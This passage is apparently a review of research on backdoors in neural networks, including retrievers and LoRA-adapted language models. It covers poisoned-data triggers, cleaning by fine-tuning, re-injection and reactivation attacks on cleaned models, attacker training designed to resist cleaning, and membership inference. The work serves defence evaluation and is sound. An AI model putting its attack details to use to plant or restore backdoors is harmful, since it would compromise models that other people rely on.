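# Re-injection and membership inference attacks on models cleaned of backdoors by fine-tuning

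## Backdoors, cleaning by fine-tuning, and membership inference

A backdoor in a neural network is a learned rule that makes the network give an output chosen by an attacker whenever the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The network behaves normally on all other inputs. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built a backdoor into a classifier for US street signs. It mistook a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it for a speed limit sign, but lost less than 1% of its accuracy on ordinary signs, so a user who tested it only on ordinary photographs would not notice the backdoor.

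The usual way to remove a backdoor is to train the suspect network a little further on clean data, and in most published tests the trigger then stops working. Researchers disagree about whether this erases the backdoor or leaves most of it in the weights, in which case an attacker could easily restore it. Fine-tuning also matters for privacy, because an attacker can sometimes infer which records a network was trained on, and cleaning the network means training it on records again.

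### How poisoned samples plant a backdoor

Most of the backdoors in this literature enter through the training data. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 colour training photographs, each 32×32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplanes, frogs and trucks. The attacker stamps a 3×3-pixel checkerboard patch into the lower right corner of 10% of the images, or 5,000, and relabels them all as class 0, airplane. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, then trains on the whole set for 100 epochs, or passes through the data.

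Ordinary training is enough to install the backdoor. It adjusts the weights to lower the average error over all 50,000 images, and the stamped ones show every sort of object under a single label. Only the patch predicts that label in the stamped images, so the network learns to associate the two. Let $f$ be the network, $x$ a clean image with true label $y$, $t(x)$ the same image with the trigger added, and $c$ the attacker's class. Training on the mixed data pushes the network towards both $f(x)=y$ and $f(t(x))=c$.

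The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs for which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Min and colleagues' poisoned network had an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 93.73%, compared with 0.57% and 95.07% for the same architecture trained on unpoisoned data. The only outward sign of the backdoor was therefore a 1.3-point loss of accuracy, which a user would not notice without a clean network for comparison. Judged by these two measures alone, Feature Shift Tuning, a variant of fine-tuning, then appeared to repair the network completely. It lowered the ASR to 0.07%, below that of the network trained on unpoisoned data, and left clean accuracy at 93.41%.

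The ASR depends on whether the test includes images that already belong to the target class, which matters when comparing papers. A tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images are airplanes, so if the test includes them, a network with no backdoor still scores about 10% by classifying stamped airplanes correctly. If the test excludes them, the same network scores close to zero, as in the worked case. A leftover ASR of 8% can therefore be alarming if the test excludes airplanes but ordinary if it includes them.

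The poison ratio is the share of training samples that carry the trigger and the attacker's label. The worked case uses a ratio of 10%, which favors the attacker. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added about 50 poisoned samples to a face recognition dataset of about 600,000, a ratio below 0.01%, and still got an ASR above 90%.

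Five attacks recur in the experiments, and they differ mainly in the trigger:

- BadNets, the attack of the worked case, stamps the same visible patch on every image.
- Blended, which Chen and colleagues introduced, mixes a fixed pattern faintly into the whole picture.
- WaNet bends the picture very slightly with a smooth warp. In the tests that Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, ran with human inspectors, people misjudged 28% of the images they saw, against 7.4% for patches.
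- Input-Aware uses a second network to make a different trigger for each image, and Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, trained the classifier so that one image's trigger does not work on another.
- SSBA, from Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, hides a short text string in each image as invisible noise, which again differs from image to image.

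A sixth attack, the label-consistent attack (LC), appears in some of the tables. It stamps only images that already belong to the target class, so a person who checks the labels finds them all correct.

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) classifies BadNets, Blended, SSBA and LC as attacks that only require adding samples to someone's dataset, and WaNet and Input-Aware as attacks that require control of the training process. BackdoorBench is the field's common test suite, with code for 20 attacks and 32 defences, and several of the main experiments on cleaned models use it.

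The evidence on backdoor defences comes mostly from small images. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on these defences from 2018 to 2025 and found that over 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Only about a fifth of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a much harder photo dataset.

### How backdoored models reach users, and how users clean them

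Gu and colleagues described two ways a backdoored model can reach a user. In one, the user sends data and a network design to a company, which trains the model and returns poisoned weights. In the other, the user downloads a finished model from a public repository and adapts it to a new task. Adaptation does not reliably remove the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained their US sign classifier to recognise Swedish signs, its accuracy still fell by 25% on average when the trigger was in the picture. Abad and colleagues give models from community sites such as Hugging Face and datasets from sites such as Kaggle as the present-day equivalents. For language models, a LoRA adapter can carry the same risk, because whoever trained it chose what it does. The adapter is a small set of low-rank weight changes that a user adds to a frozen model to customise it.

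Few users can replace a backdoored network by training a new one from scratch. Gu and colleagues say that training a large image network takes weeks of computation on many processors, which is why people outsource the work or download the result, whereas adapting an existing network often took a few hours on a single graphics processor. A user who has only the weights may also lack the original training data. A user who has the data but doesn't know which samples carry the trigger would plant the backdoor again by training on all of it.

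Users therefore try to clean the network they have. Cleaning, which many papers call purification, means changing a backdoored model's weights to lower the ASR while keeping clean accuracy high. Nearly 60% of the defences in Abad and colleagues' survey act after training, a category that includes both cleaning models and detecting backdoors in finished ones. The defender normally has some trusted clean data, called the cleaning set, but does not know the trigger. Cleaning methods fall into a few families.

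Plain fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the cleaning set. Defenders hope the weights will drift away from the old rule, since nothing in that set rewards it. Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, rely on a version called super-fine-tuning, in which the learning rate (the size of each weight change) moves between high and low values.

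Pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, on the premise that these are the most likely to carry the backdoor and can be removed with little loss of accuracy. The defence in *Fine-Pruning* (2018) prunes the model and then fine-tunes it. In tests, it nullified most of the targeted backdoors, but it only reduced the success rate of an untargeted traffic-sign attack, which aimed to cause any wrong answer, from 99% to 29%.

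A third approach is to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse, the classic method, searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign any image to a given class, and repeats the search for every class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, that pattern is probably close to the trigger. The defender then adds the pattern to clean images and trains the network on them with their correct labels so that it learns to ignore the pattern, a step usually called unlearning. The search assumes that one trigger works on all images, which is not true of Input-Aware and SSBA.

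Adversarial unlearning does not need a faithful reconstruction of the trigger. In *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021) formulate it as two opposing optimisations. The inner one looks for the change to the input that most increases the network's error, and the outer one adjusts the weights to reduce the error that change causes. Their algorithm, I-BAU, needs only a small clean dataset.

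### Two questions about a cleaned model

Once cleaning has brought the ASR near zero, can an attacker still restore the old backdoor with little effort, and can an outsider tell whose records were in the training data? Sha and colleagues put both questions under "backdoor sequela", their name for a change in a model's vulnerability to other attacks caused by removing its backdoor. Later research includes many experiments on the return of the backdoor, across many defences, but very few on membership inference after cleaning.

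Anyone who can train a network can put a backdoor into it, whether or not it had one before. Re-injecting an old backdoor is therefore informative about the cleaning only if it takes fewer epochs, or fewer triggered samples, than planting the same backdoor in a network that never had one.

An attacker can bring a backdoor back in two ways, and papers use overlapping names for them. In re-injection, the attacker trains the cleaned model on triggered samples, which changes its weights so that the original trigger works again for anyone who knows it. Min and colleagues use a standardised form of this, the Retuning Attack, with a small dataset and a few epochs.

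In reactivation at inference, the attacker changes only the input and leaves the weights alone. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) describes this as a fourth stage, after data poisoning, training and cleaning. The cleaned model no longer assigns images carrying the original trigger $\xi$ to the attacker's class. The attacker therefore searches for a small adjustment $\Delta$, the same for every image, such that the model assigns images carrying $\xi+\Delta$ to that class.

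Re-injection requires someone to alter the model after its owner has cleaned it. This is hard if the owner keeps the weights on a private server, but trivial if the owner publishes them for others to train further. Reactivation at inference can work on a model whose weights outsiders cannot change, but finding $\Delta$ takes either read access to the weights (called white-box access), many queries, or a similar model to practise on. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs.

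### Membership inference

Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual example of the privacy risk, a model trained on the clinical records of people with a sensitive disease. Anyone who learns that a patient's record was in the training set also learns, with high confidence, that the patient has the disease.

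Membership inference is possible because models behave differently on data they have seen. Training passes over the same records repeatedly, adjusting the weights to reduce the error on them, and the network learns details peculiar to single records as well as general patterns. In Khalil and colleagues' experiments, a small network reached 99.97% accuracy on its CIFAR-10 training images and 87.91% on new ones. This gap is called overfitting. The model also tends to be more confident in the correct class for training records, so their cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of error, tends to be lower. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class, so a probability of 99% gives a loss of about 0.01 and a probability of 50% gives a loss of about 0.69.

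To use this difference, an attack computes a score for each record, compares it with a threshold, and outputs "member" or "non-member". *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest version, which labels a record a member if the model's loss on it is below the average loss over the training set. Stronger attacks use similar data to train "shadow models" that imitate the target, and learn from them what the outputs look like for records a model has and has not seen. Most of these attacks need only black-box access.

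Researchers usually test the attack on equal numbers of members and non-members and report its accuracy. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time on such a test, as would answering "member" every time. An attack's success is therefore judged by how far its accuracy exceeds 50%, and the margin is often small. For the small network just mentioned, the best result from a simple attack corresponds to an accuracy of about 61%.

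Accuracy can mislead, however, because it averages over everyone. Suppose a test has 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. One attack labels 600 of the members and 400 of the non-members as members. Its accuracy is 60%, but 40% of the people it labels as members are not. Another attack labels only 50 members and one non-member as members. Its accuracy is only 52%, but 50 of its 51 labels are right, so it is clearly the greater threat to those 50 people.

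The true positive rate at a low false positive rate captures this. The analyst sets the threshold so strictly that the attack wrongly labels very few non-members as members, say one in a thousand, and then counts the share of members it still identifies. In the invented test, the second attack has a true positive rate of 5% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Wang and colleagues report that this has become the standard measure of practical effectiveness, after earlier researchers argued that average measures often fail to track success at low false positive rates. They also found that different attacks identify largely different members of the same training set, and that combining several attacks on CIFAR-10 raised the true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate to about five times that of the best single attack. A model that withstands one attack may therefore still expose people to another.

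The exposure is also uneven across training records. Khalil and colleagues found that even networks without marked overfitting leak some of their training records, and that these are often outliers, such as noisy or hard-to-classify images far from the typical example of their class. Averaging over the whole training set can hide these leaks completely.

For a cleaned model, "member" can mean a member of the original training set or of the cleaning set, so one has to specify which. The two sets may be separate collections from different people, or they may be nearly the same. In Sha and colleagues' membership tests, the cleaning set was a clean version of the original training set, so the network had trained on most of those images both before and during cleaning.

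## The case that fine-tuning is enough

In December 2022, Sha and colleagues argued that fine-tuning is enough to clean a backdoored network, contrary to most earlier work. *Fine-Pruning*, the 2018 paper that combined pruning with fine-tuning, had also tested fine-tuning alone on three backdoored networks. Fine-tuning cut the ASR from 100% to 0% on a face recogniser, but only from 77% to 43.5% on a spoken-digit recogniser and from 99.1% to 92.1% on a traffic-sign detector.

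*Fine-Pruning* attributes the backdoor's survival to the idle neurons that its pruning step removes. Gradient descent changes a neuron's weights only if some training input activates it, so fine-tuning on clean data would leave those neurons unchanged. The paper's results only partly support this explanation. They include a second attack, which forces the backdoor into the neurons that handle clean inputs, where fine-tuning should reach it. On the traffic signs, fine-tuning did much better against this attack than against the first, cutting the ASR from 89.9% to 41.9%. On the spoken digits, it did slightly worse than against the first and left an ASR of 52%.

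The paper recommended fine-tuning at a lower learning rate than in the original training, since the final weights were expected to lie close to the ones the attacker supplied. It also pointed out that adding enough random noise to the weights before fine-tuning must make the network forget the trigger, because in the limit this amounts to training from scratch. It left open how much noise was needed.

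### Three settings

Sha and colleagues argue, in effect, that fine-tuning with a high learning rate changes the weights enough to remove a backdoor, and that many users do not need a high rate. They tested six attacks on image classifiers, each with a poison ratio of 10%, in three settings that differ in what the user does with the backdoored network.

In the encoder setting, the user downloads an encoder, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers, and trains a small classifier on top of it. The attack tested was BadEncoder, which trains the encoder to give triggered images nearly the same numbers as one image chosen by the attacker. Attacks of this kind normally assume that the user freezes the encoder. Sha and colleagues instead let all the weights change, which is common practice because it improves accuracy. They adapted an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 to STL10, another set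 of photographs in ten classes. The ASR was 99.8% with the encoder frozen, but fell to 12.7% after one epoch of training the whole network, which took about 15 seconds. The user would have done this training anyway, so the cleaning requires no extra computing.

This part of the evidence is weaker than it looks because it rests on a single, fragile attack. When an encoder trained on STL10 was adapted to CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was only 0.2% even with the encoder frozen, so fine-tuning had no working backdoor left to remove.

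In the transfer setting, the user takes a finished classifier, replaces its last layer and trains the whole network on a new task. Gu and colleagues had found that a backdoor survived in this setting when a network was moved from US to Swedish road signs. Sha and colleagues planted five different backdoors in networks trained on CIFAR-100 and adapted the networks to CIFAR-10 and to a set of German traffic signs. The attacker's original class disappears with the old last layer, so they checked whether the networks still put triggered images in a single class. Plain fine-tuning weakened most of the backdoors but did not remove them. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the ASR fell from 94.5% to 37.8% after one epoch, then hovered around 20%. Super-fine-tuning brought it to 9.6% within three epochs.

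The standalone setting is the hardest. The user runs the downloaded network unchanged on the task it was trained for, so fine-tuning is an extra step, and the network already performs well on the data the user would fine-tune it with. Sha and colleagues gave the defender a clean copy of the entire training set, but plain fine-tuning for 100 epochs still left the Blended attack on CIFAR-10 with an ASR of 97.8%. Super-fine-tuning lowered the ASR from 99.8% to 8.1%, and in most cases clean accuracy did not drop even after the first epoch.

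The paper gives inconsistent figures for the ASR that remains after super-fine-tuning against BadNets in this setting. The comparison with other defences reports 0.9% on CIFAR-10, while the introduction reports 6.9% in one passage and 7.3% in another. Any of these would normally count as a successful cleaning, but the inconsistency is a reason not to read much into a remaining ASR of a few percentage points.

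### How super-fine-tuning works

Plain fine-tuning, as Sha and colleagues define it, keeps the learning rate of the original training. Super-fine-tuning changes only that rate. Each training step moves the weights $w$ against the gradient of the loss $L$,

$$w \leftarrow w - \varepsilon \nabla L(w),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the learning rate. The schedule has two phases:

1. For about ten epochs, $\varepsilon$ climbs in a straight line from a base rate of 0.0003 to a peak of 0.1, drops back to the base, and climbs again. The peak is more than 300 times the base rate.
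2. For the remaining epochs, $\varepsilon$ keeps swinging, but only between 0.0003 and 0.001. Sha and colleagues added this phase to reduce overfitting.

Sha and colleagues borrowed the idea from "super-convergence", an earlier finding that regular swings in the learning rate can make networks train much faster. They applied it to backdoors because of experiments with fixed rates. At a rate of 0.0001, the backdoor was still there after 100 epochs. At 0.001 it faded gradually over 100 epochs, and at 0.1 it disappeared within one. The result at 0.001 is hard to reconcile with the Blended figure of 97.8%, since the paper gives 0.001 as the rate of the original training, which plain fine-tuning reuses. High rates also damaged clean accuracy, while low rates preserved it, so they alternated between the two.

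This finding is empirical, but it has a plausible explanation. A large learning rate moves the weights far from where the attacker left them, which damages both the backdoor and the model's accuracy on clean images. Further training on the cleaning set restores the accuracy, because every batch rewards correct answers on clean images, but it doesn't restore the backdoor, because no batch contains the trigger. If this is right, the failures that *Fine-Pruning* reported may be due more to small learning rates than to fine-tuning itself.

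The method also takes little computing time and needs very little knowledge. The defender does not have to find the trigger, guess the attacker's class or decide which neurons to remove. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs the trigger, took about one GPU hour to remove BadNets from a CIFAR-100 network, while super-fine-tuning took about nine minutes. Neural Cleanse also failed to detect WaNet, Input-Aware and the Low Frequency attack (LF), whose trigger is designed to give poisoned images much the same frequency spectrum as clean ones. Of the seven defences that Sha and colleagues compared on CIFAR-10, only Neural Cleanse and super-fine-tuning worked against Blended.

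A defender who holds the whole training set in clean form could train a new network and be certain it has no backdoor, so the standalone results show a saving in time more than a new capability. The original training took 200 epochs, and super-fine-tuning has most of its effect in the first few. A user who has only a fraction of the data would get a poor network by training from scratch, so what matters for that user is how little clean data fine-tuning can work with.

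### How much clean data fine-tuning needs

Sha and colleagues found that their own method, super-fine-tuning, fails against some attacks when it has too little clean data. With 20% of the clean training set, or 10,000 images, it reduced the success rate of the Blended attack on CIFAR-10 to 4.4%. With 10%, the success rate was still 95.4%, and the LF backdoor also survived.

They responded by raising the first peak from 0.1 to 0.3, which cut the ASR of Blended on CIFAR-100 from 98.8% to 0.4%, again with 10% of the data. The higher peak also lowered accuracy, from 91.9% to 88.1% on the CIFAR-10 network attacked with Blended. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure the ASR, and so cannot tell whether a peak of 0.1 has worked or whether a higher one is worth losing almost four points of accuracy.

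Most later experiments use even less data, typically 5% of the training set. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023), Zhu, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored CIFAR-10 networks on 2,500 clean images for 100 epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.01. In *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2025), Wei, Liu and Zha ran plain fine-tuning as a baseline with the same architecture, poison ratio and share of clean data. Both groups took their attack settings from BackdoorBench. Before cleaning, every ASR in the table below was about 90% or higher.

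| Attack | ASR after plain fine-tuning, Zhu and colleagues | ASR after plain fine-tuning, Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| WaNet | 1.3% | 17.1% |
| Input-Aware | 65.9% | 1.7% |
| SSBA | 90.0% | 74.8% |
| LF | 93.9% | 78.4% |
| Blended | 82.2% | 96.1% |

In both sets of results, plain fine-tuning removes BadNets, the oldest and most visible attack, but hardly affects Blended, LF or SSBA. A defence tested only on BadNets has therefore passed an easy test. The figures for Input-Aware are 65.9% in one study and 1.7% in the other, although the two experiments appear nearly identical, so a single figure is weak evidence of how well fine-tuning works against that attack.

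The amount of clean data matters more for some attacks than for others. When Zhu and colleagues doubled it to 10%, the ASR of Input-Aware fell to 10.4% and that of SSBA to 65.3%, but Blended stayed at 77.2%. With only 1%, or 500 images, the ASR of LF was 98.9%, almost the same as before fine-tuning. The pattern on the harder Tiny ImageNet dataset was the same as on CIFAR-10, with an ASR under 1% for BadNets and WaNet and around 90% for Blended, SSBA and LF.

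### Why plain fine-tuning gets stuck

To find the reason, Zhu and colleagues compared the weights of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer before and after fine-tuning, and found that most had barely changed. A backdoored network already fits clean images well, so its error on them is small, and so are the gradients that update the weights. They also found no marked difference between the gradients of the neurons most closely tied to the trigger and those of the rest. This does not fit the account in *Fine-Pruning* very well, because if idle neurons were the whole problem, the backdoor's neurons should have changed less than the others.

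Wei and colleagues asked in which direction the weights move. Let $\theta_{init}$ be the backdoored weights and $\theta_{ft}$ the weights after plain fine-tuning. They measured the network at points along the straight line through both,

$$\theta_t = \theta_{init} + t\,(\theta_{ft} - \theta_{init}),$$

so that $t=0$ is the backdoored network, $t=1$ the fine-tuned one, and $t=2$ lies twice as far out in the same direction. They fine-tuned on all the clean images available, so a lack of data could not explain the result. At each point they recorded the error on clean images and the "backdoor loss", which is low as long as the trigger works.

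For WaNet, Input-Aware and SSBA, the clean error fell steadily between $t=0$ and $t=1$ while the backdoor loss stayed flat, so fine-tuning had improved clean performance but left the weights in a region where the trigger still works. Between $t=1$ and $t=2$, the backdoor loss rose sharply and the ASR fell, with little harm to clean performance, which shows that fine-tuning had moved the weights in the right direction but stopped too early.

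A short calculation makes the shape of this curve plausible. The attacker trained the network to respond to the trigger, so one can assume that $\theta_{init}$ is a minimum of the backdoor loss $L_{bd}$, where its gradient is zero. The first term that remains in a Taylor expansion is then the quadratic one,

$$L_{bd}(\theta_t) - L_{bd}(\theta_{init}) \approx \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\theta_{ft}-\theta_{init})^{\top} H\,(\theta_{ft}-\theta_{init}),$$

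where the matrix $H$ describes how steeply the loss curves around the minimum. Close to the start the backdoor loss hardly changes, and doubling the distance quadruples the change. Wei and colleagues present this as a rough local guide, which is all it can be for a deep network.

Their result makes the case that fine-tuning is enough stronger than it was in 2022. It suggests that a high learning rate works because large steps move the weights a long way, which implies that other ways of moving them far should work too. Both groups built such a method. Zhu and colleagues' method, FT-SAM, begins each step by finding the small change to the weights that would most increase the error on clean images, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error at that shifted point. It allows larger shifts for larger weights, because the neurons most involved in the backdoor tend to have large weights. With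 5% of the data, FT-SAM cut the average ASR over ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 95.7% to 2.5%, while plain fine-tuning cut it to 38.8%. Even with 500 images, FT-SAM kept the ASR of every attack below 5%.

Wei and colleagues' method, Distance-Driven Detoxification (D3), directly pushes the weights of the network's linear layers as far as possible from their starting values while limiting the clean error. It left an average ASR of 0.5% over seven attacks and 0.2% on Blended. Both methods fine-tune on clean data and need no knowledge of the trigger. So by the measure Sha and colleagues use, fine-tuning can still work when data is scarce, provided it isn't done carelessly.

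### An attacker who expects fine-tuning

All the backdoors discussed so far came from attackers who took no precautions against cleaning. The quadratic formula also implies that an attacker can make cleaning harder by making $H$ small. If the loss is flat around the backdoored weights, a defender has to move the weights much further before the trigger stops working.

Wei and colleagues tested this by training backdoored networks with a method that seeks flat minima, at three strengths, and then cleaning them with several kinds of fine-tuning, including Sha and colleagues' super-fine-tuning. As the strength rose, super-fine-tuning left attack success rates (ASRs) of 46%, 64% and 73% for BadNets, and 89%, 92% and 95% for Blended. It did worse than plain fine-tuning in all six cases. FT-SAM did little better, leaving ASRs of up to 55% for BadNets and 92% for Blended. D3 kept the ASR below 3%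 throughout, and Feature Shift Tuning kept it at or below 4% for BadNets and 13% for Blended.

Super-fine-tuning probably failed on Blended partly because the cleaning set was small. Wei and colleagues used 5% of the training data by default, half the amount at which Sha and colleagues had already seen Blended survive a peak learning rate of 0.1. A higher peak might have helped. The small cleaning set is a weaker explanation for the BadNets results, because super-fine-tuning had not had trouble removing BadNets before, and plain fine-tuning on the same share of data had almost entirely removed the ordinary version of the attack. Varying the learning rate is therefore not enough, at least against an attacker who controls the training and knows what the defender will do.

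### Search retrievers and language models

Sha and colleagues worked only with image classifiers, and later results suggest that their conclusion does not carry over easily to other models. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) planted a backdoor in a retriever, the model that picks out documents for an AI search agent to read. After five epochs of fine-tuning on 27,500 clean examples, the agent scored 55.5 out of 100 for correct answers on ordinary questions and 25.5 on triggered questions, compared with 25.6 on triggered questions before fine-tuning.

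Backdoors can also be harder to remove from large language models because updating all the weights takes a lot of compute, so many users train a LoRA adapter and leave the original weights frozen. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) found that a backdoor in the frozen model tends to survive when the user trains the adapter on clean data. Full fine-tuning can at least partly overwrite the backdoor.

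The usual explanation had been that a low-rank update has too little capacity to undo a backdoor. Luong and Chen argue that the update is mainly too weak, and show what "too weak" means for a simple linear classifier. Write the adapted weights as

$$W' = W_{pre} + s\,\Delta W,$$

where $W_{pre}$ is the frozen matrix, $\Delta W$ the adapter's update and $s$ a scaling factor. On a triggered input, the backdoor wins if the attacker's class scores higher than the correct one. How hard each matrix can push the scores depends on its largest singular value, the most by which it can stretch any input. Call these values $\sigma_{pre}$ and $\sigma_\Delta$. The frozen weights push towards the attacker's class with a strength of $\rho_{bd}\,\sigma_{pre}$, where $\rho_{bd}$ lies between 0 and 1. The update pushes back with a strength of at least $s(\rho_{cl}-\rho_{tr})\,\sigma_\Delta$. Here $\rho_{cl}$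 measures how clearly the update favours the correct class on clean inputs, and $\rho_{tr}$ how much the trigger can interfere with that. The correct class wins once the second push exceeds the first, which happens when

$$s > \frac{\rho_{bd}}{\rho_{cl}-\rho_{tr}} \cdot \frac{\sigma_{pre}}{\sigma_\Delta},$$

provided that $\rho_{cl}$ is larger than $\rho_{tr}$. (Luong and Chen define $\rho_{bd}$ as a lower limit on the backdoor's strength, but the threshold follows only if it is the exact strength.)

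In the language models Luong and Chen measured, $\sigma_\Delta$ was far smaller than $\sigma_{pre}$ in every layer, so an ordinary adapter cannot reach the threshold. One backdoored model, trained on film reviews, already classified 86% of a set of customer reviews correctly before fine-tuning, so the adapter had little left to learn and $\rho_{cl}$ also stayed small. Zhu and colleagues found a similar obstacle in image networks, where a model that already performs well on clean data has little to drive its weights away from the backdoor. Luong and Chen's remedy also resembles the ones for images. It strengthens the update and steers it away from the main directions of the frozen weights, and it reduced the ASR substantially.

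In these experiments, the adapter is the cleaning tool and the backdoor is in the underlying model. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026) studies backdoors hidden in adapters themselves, and cites the result as one reason why recent defences edit an adapter's weights directly instead of training them further. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) treats fine-tuning on clean prompts and answers as the simple baseline for language models. It notes that the more elaborate defences built on this baseline remove backdoors from some models but not others, depending on the attack. A defender who knows the trigger can fine-tune more directly, by putting the trigger into ordinary prompts and training the model to answer them normally, but the defender in Sha and colleagues' work does not know the trigger.

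### Backdoor sequela and the re-injection test

In medicine, a sequela is a condition that remains after an illness or follows from it. Sha and colleagues proposed backdoor sequela as another standard for judging defences, because the attack success rate and clean accuracy would not reveal such after-effects. Their membership inference attack, run in the standalone setting like the re-injection test, became slightly less accurate after super-fine-tuning.

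In their re-injection test, Sha and colleagues assumed a very strong attacker who could change the cleaned network's weights, knew the old trigger, and still had the old training recipe, including the learning rate. The attacker made new triggered images and trained the cleaned network on a poisoned dataset with that recipe. Sha and colleagues varied the poison ratio from 10% down to 0.01%, which for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would mean from 5,000 triggered images down to five. They tracked the attack success rate for 25 epochs and repeated the test on a network that had never had a backdoor.

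At a poisoning ratio of 10%, BadNets regained a 93.5% attack success rate within two epochs in the super-fine-tuned CIFAR-10 network, while the clean network needed seven epochs to reach a similar level. At 1%, the clean network took 15 epochs to reach 81.9%, and networks cleaned by the defences passed that mark after three to six. At both ratios, a cleaned network learns the backdoor in roughly a fifth to two fifths of the time a clean network needs, and so after seeing the trigger proportionally fewer times.

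At a ratio of 0.1%, the ASR after three epochs was 2.3% in the super-fine-tuned network and 76.3% in one treated with anti-backdoor learning (ABL). ABL trains a network on the poisoned data, picks out the samples it learns suspiciously fast, and then trains it to unlearn them. Sha and colleagues use this contrast to show that super-fine-tuned networks are never the most vulnerable. The comparison favours super-fine-tuning, though, because they also report that ABL had left BadNets on CIFAR-10 with an ASR of 89.6%, so the ABL network may have had most of its backdoor before re-injection began. And a clean network that needs 15 epochs to learn a backdoor from 500 triggered images would probably also learn very little from 50 of them in three epochs. The 2.3% is therefore weak evidence that super-fine-tuning makes a network resistant.

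Sha and colleagues discuss numbers only for BadNets. They plot the same test for Blended, Input-Aware, LF and WaNet in an appendix but don't discuss the curves. Fine-tuning removes BadNets most easily, so the BadNets numbers are a poor guide to how fast the harder-to-remove backdoors return.

Sha and colleagues write in their abstract that super-fine-tuning has limited after-effects compared with other defences, which is fair as a ranking. At the end of the paper they make the stronger claim that it has no strong effect on how vulnerable a network is to re-injection. Their own data contradict this, since re-injection took two epochs instead of seven. They also write in their summary of the experiment that the defences in general left networks easier to backdoor than a clean network.

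The re-injection test shows that a fine-tuned network can match a clean one on ASR and accuracy and still learn the old trigger faster. Defenders of fine-tuning could reply that this hardly matters in practice, since saving five epochs on CIFAR-10 saves an attacker only minutes of computing, and the attacker could plant a backdoor in any network anyway. But *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* claims more in its title than that the remaining effect is small.

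## The case that the backdoor stays in the cleaned model

Researchers who think that cleaning only hides a backdoor point out that a low ASR shows only that the old trigger no longer produces the attacker's output. The learned rule could remain in the weights. For example, a network could still detect the trigger in its earlier layers and lose only the link from there to the attacker's class. Its ASR would then be as low as that of a network never trained on the trigger.

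Two NeurIPS 2024 papers argue that the backdoor stays in the cleaned model. Min and colleagues retrained cleaned networks on a few triggered images and measured how much the attack success rate (ASR) rose. They call the protection that most cleaning gives "superficial safety". Zhu, Liang and Wu compared activations inside backdoored networks, cleaned networks and networks that never had a backdoor, and concluded that the original backdoors "lie dormant rather than being eliminated".

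Sha and colleagues had also found that a cleaned network relearns its backdoor faster than a clean network learns it, but they treated this as a side effect of successful cleaning. Min and colleagues treat it as a sign that the cleaning failed. They propose judging a defence by its "post-purification robustness", meaning whether the ASR stays low when someone tries to restore the backdoor.

### The Retuning Attack

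The Retuning Attack uses so few triggered images that a network with no history of the backdoor should learn almost nothing from them. On CIFAR-10 it works as follows:

1. The attacker takes 1,000 training images, 2% of the full set.
2. A few of them get the trigger and the attacker's label: five for BadNets, one for Blended, ten for SSBA and two for LC. The rest are clean images with correct labels, which keep clean accuracy from falling.
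3. The attacker trains the cleaned network on this set for five epochs at a learning rate of 0.01, then measures the ASR again.

In the main experiment the poison ratio was 5%, so the original poisoning used 2,500 triggered images. Five images are 0.2% of that. Over the five epochs, the network trains on the BadNets patch 25 times and on the Blended pattern only five times, always in the same picture.

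Min and colleagues kept the numbers this low because ten BadNets images would raise the ASR of a clean network considerably. The test therefore works only within a narrow range, since with a few more triggered images a clean network would start to learn the backdoor too, and a high ASR would no longer be evidence about the cleaning.

They applied the test to five cleaning methods. FT-SAM and Feature Shift Tuning (FST) are variants of fine-tuning, and FST also reinitializes the network's final layer. I-BAU is the adversarial unlearning method of Zeng and colleagues. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) removes neurons that appear to carry the backdoor. BTI-DBF reconstructs the trigger and trains the network to ignore it. The table gives the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and includes two controls: a network that never had a backdoor, and "exact purification", in which the defender knows the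 real trigger.

| Network | Average ASR before retuning | BadNets after | Blended after | SSBA after | LC after | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| Exact purification | 1.3% | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| ANP | 1.5% | 100% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 97.9% | 83.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 100% | 100% | 94.0% | 99.3% | 98.3% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.2% | 97.9% | 87.3% |
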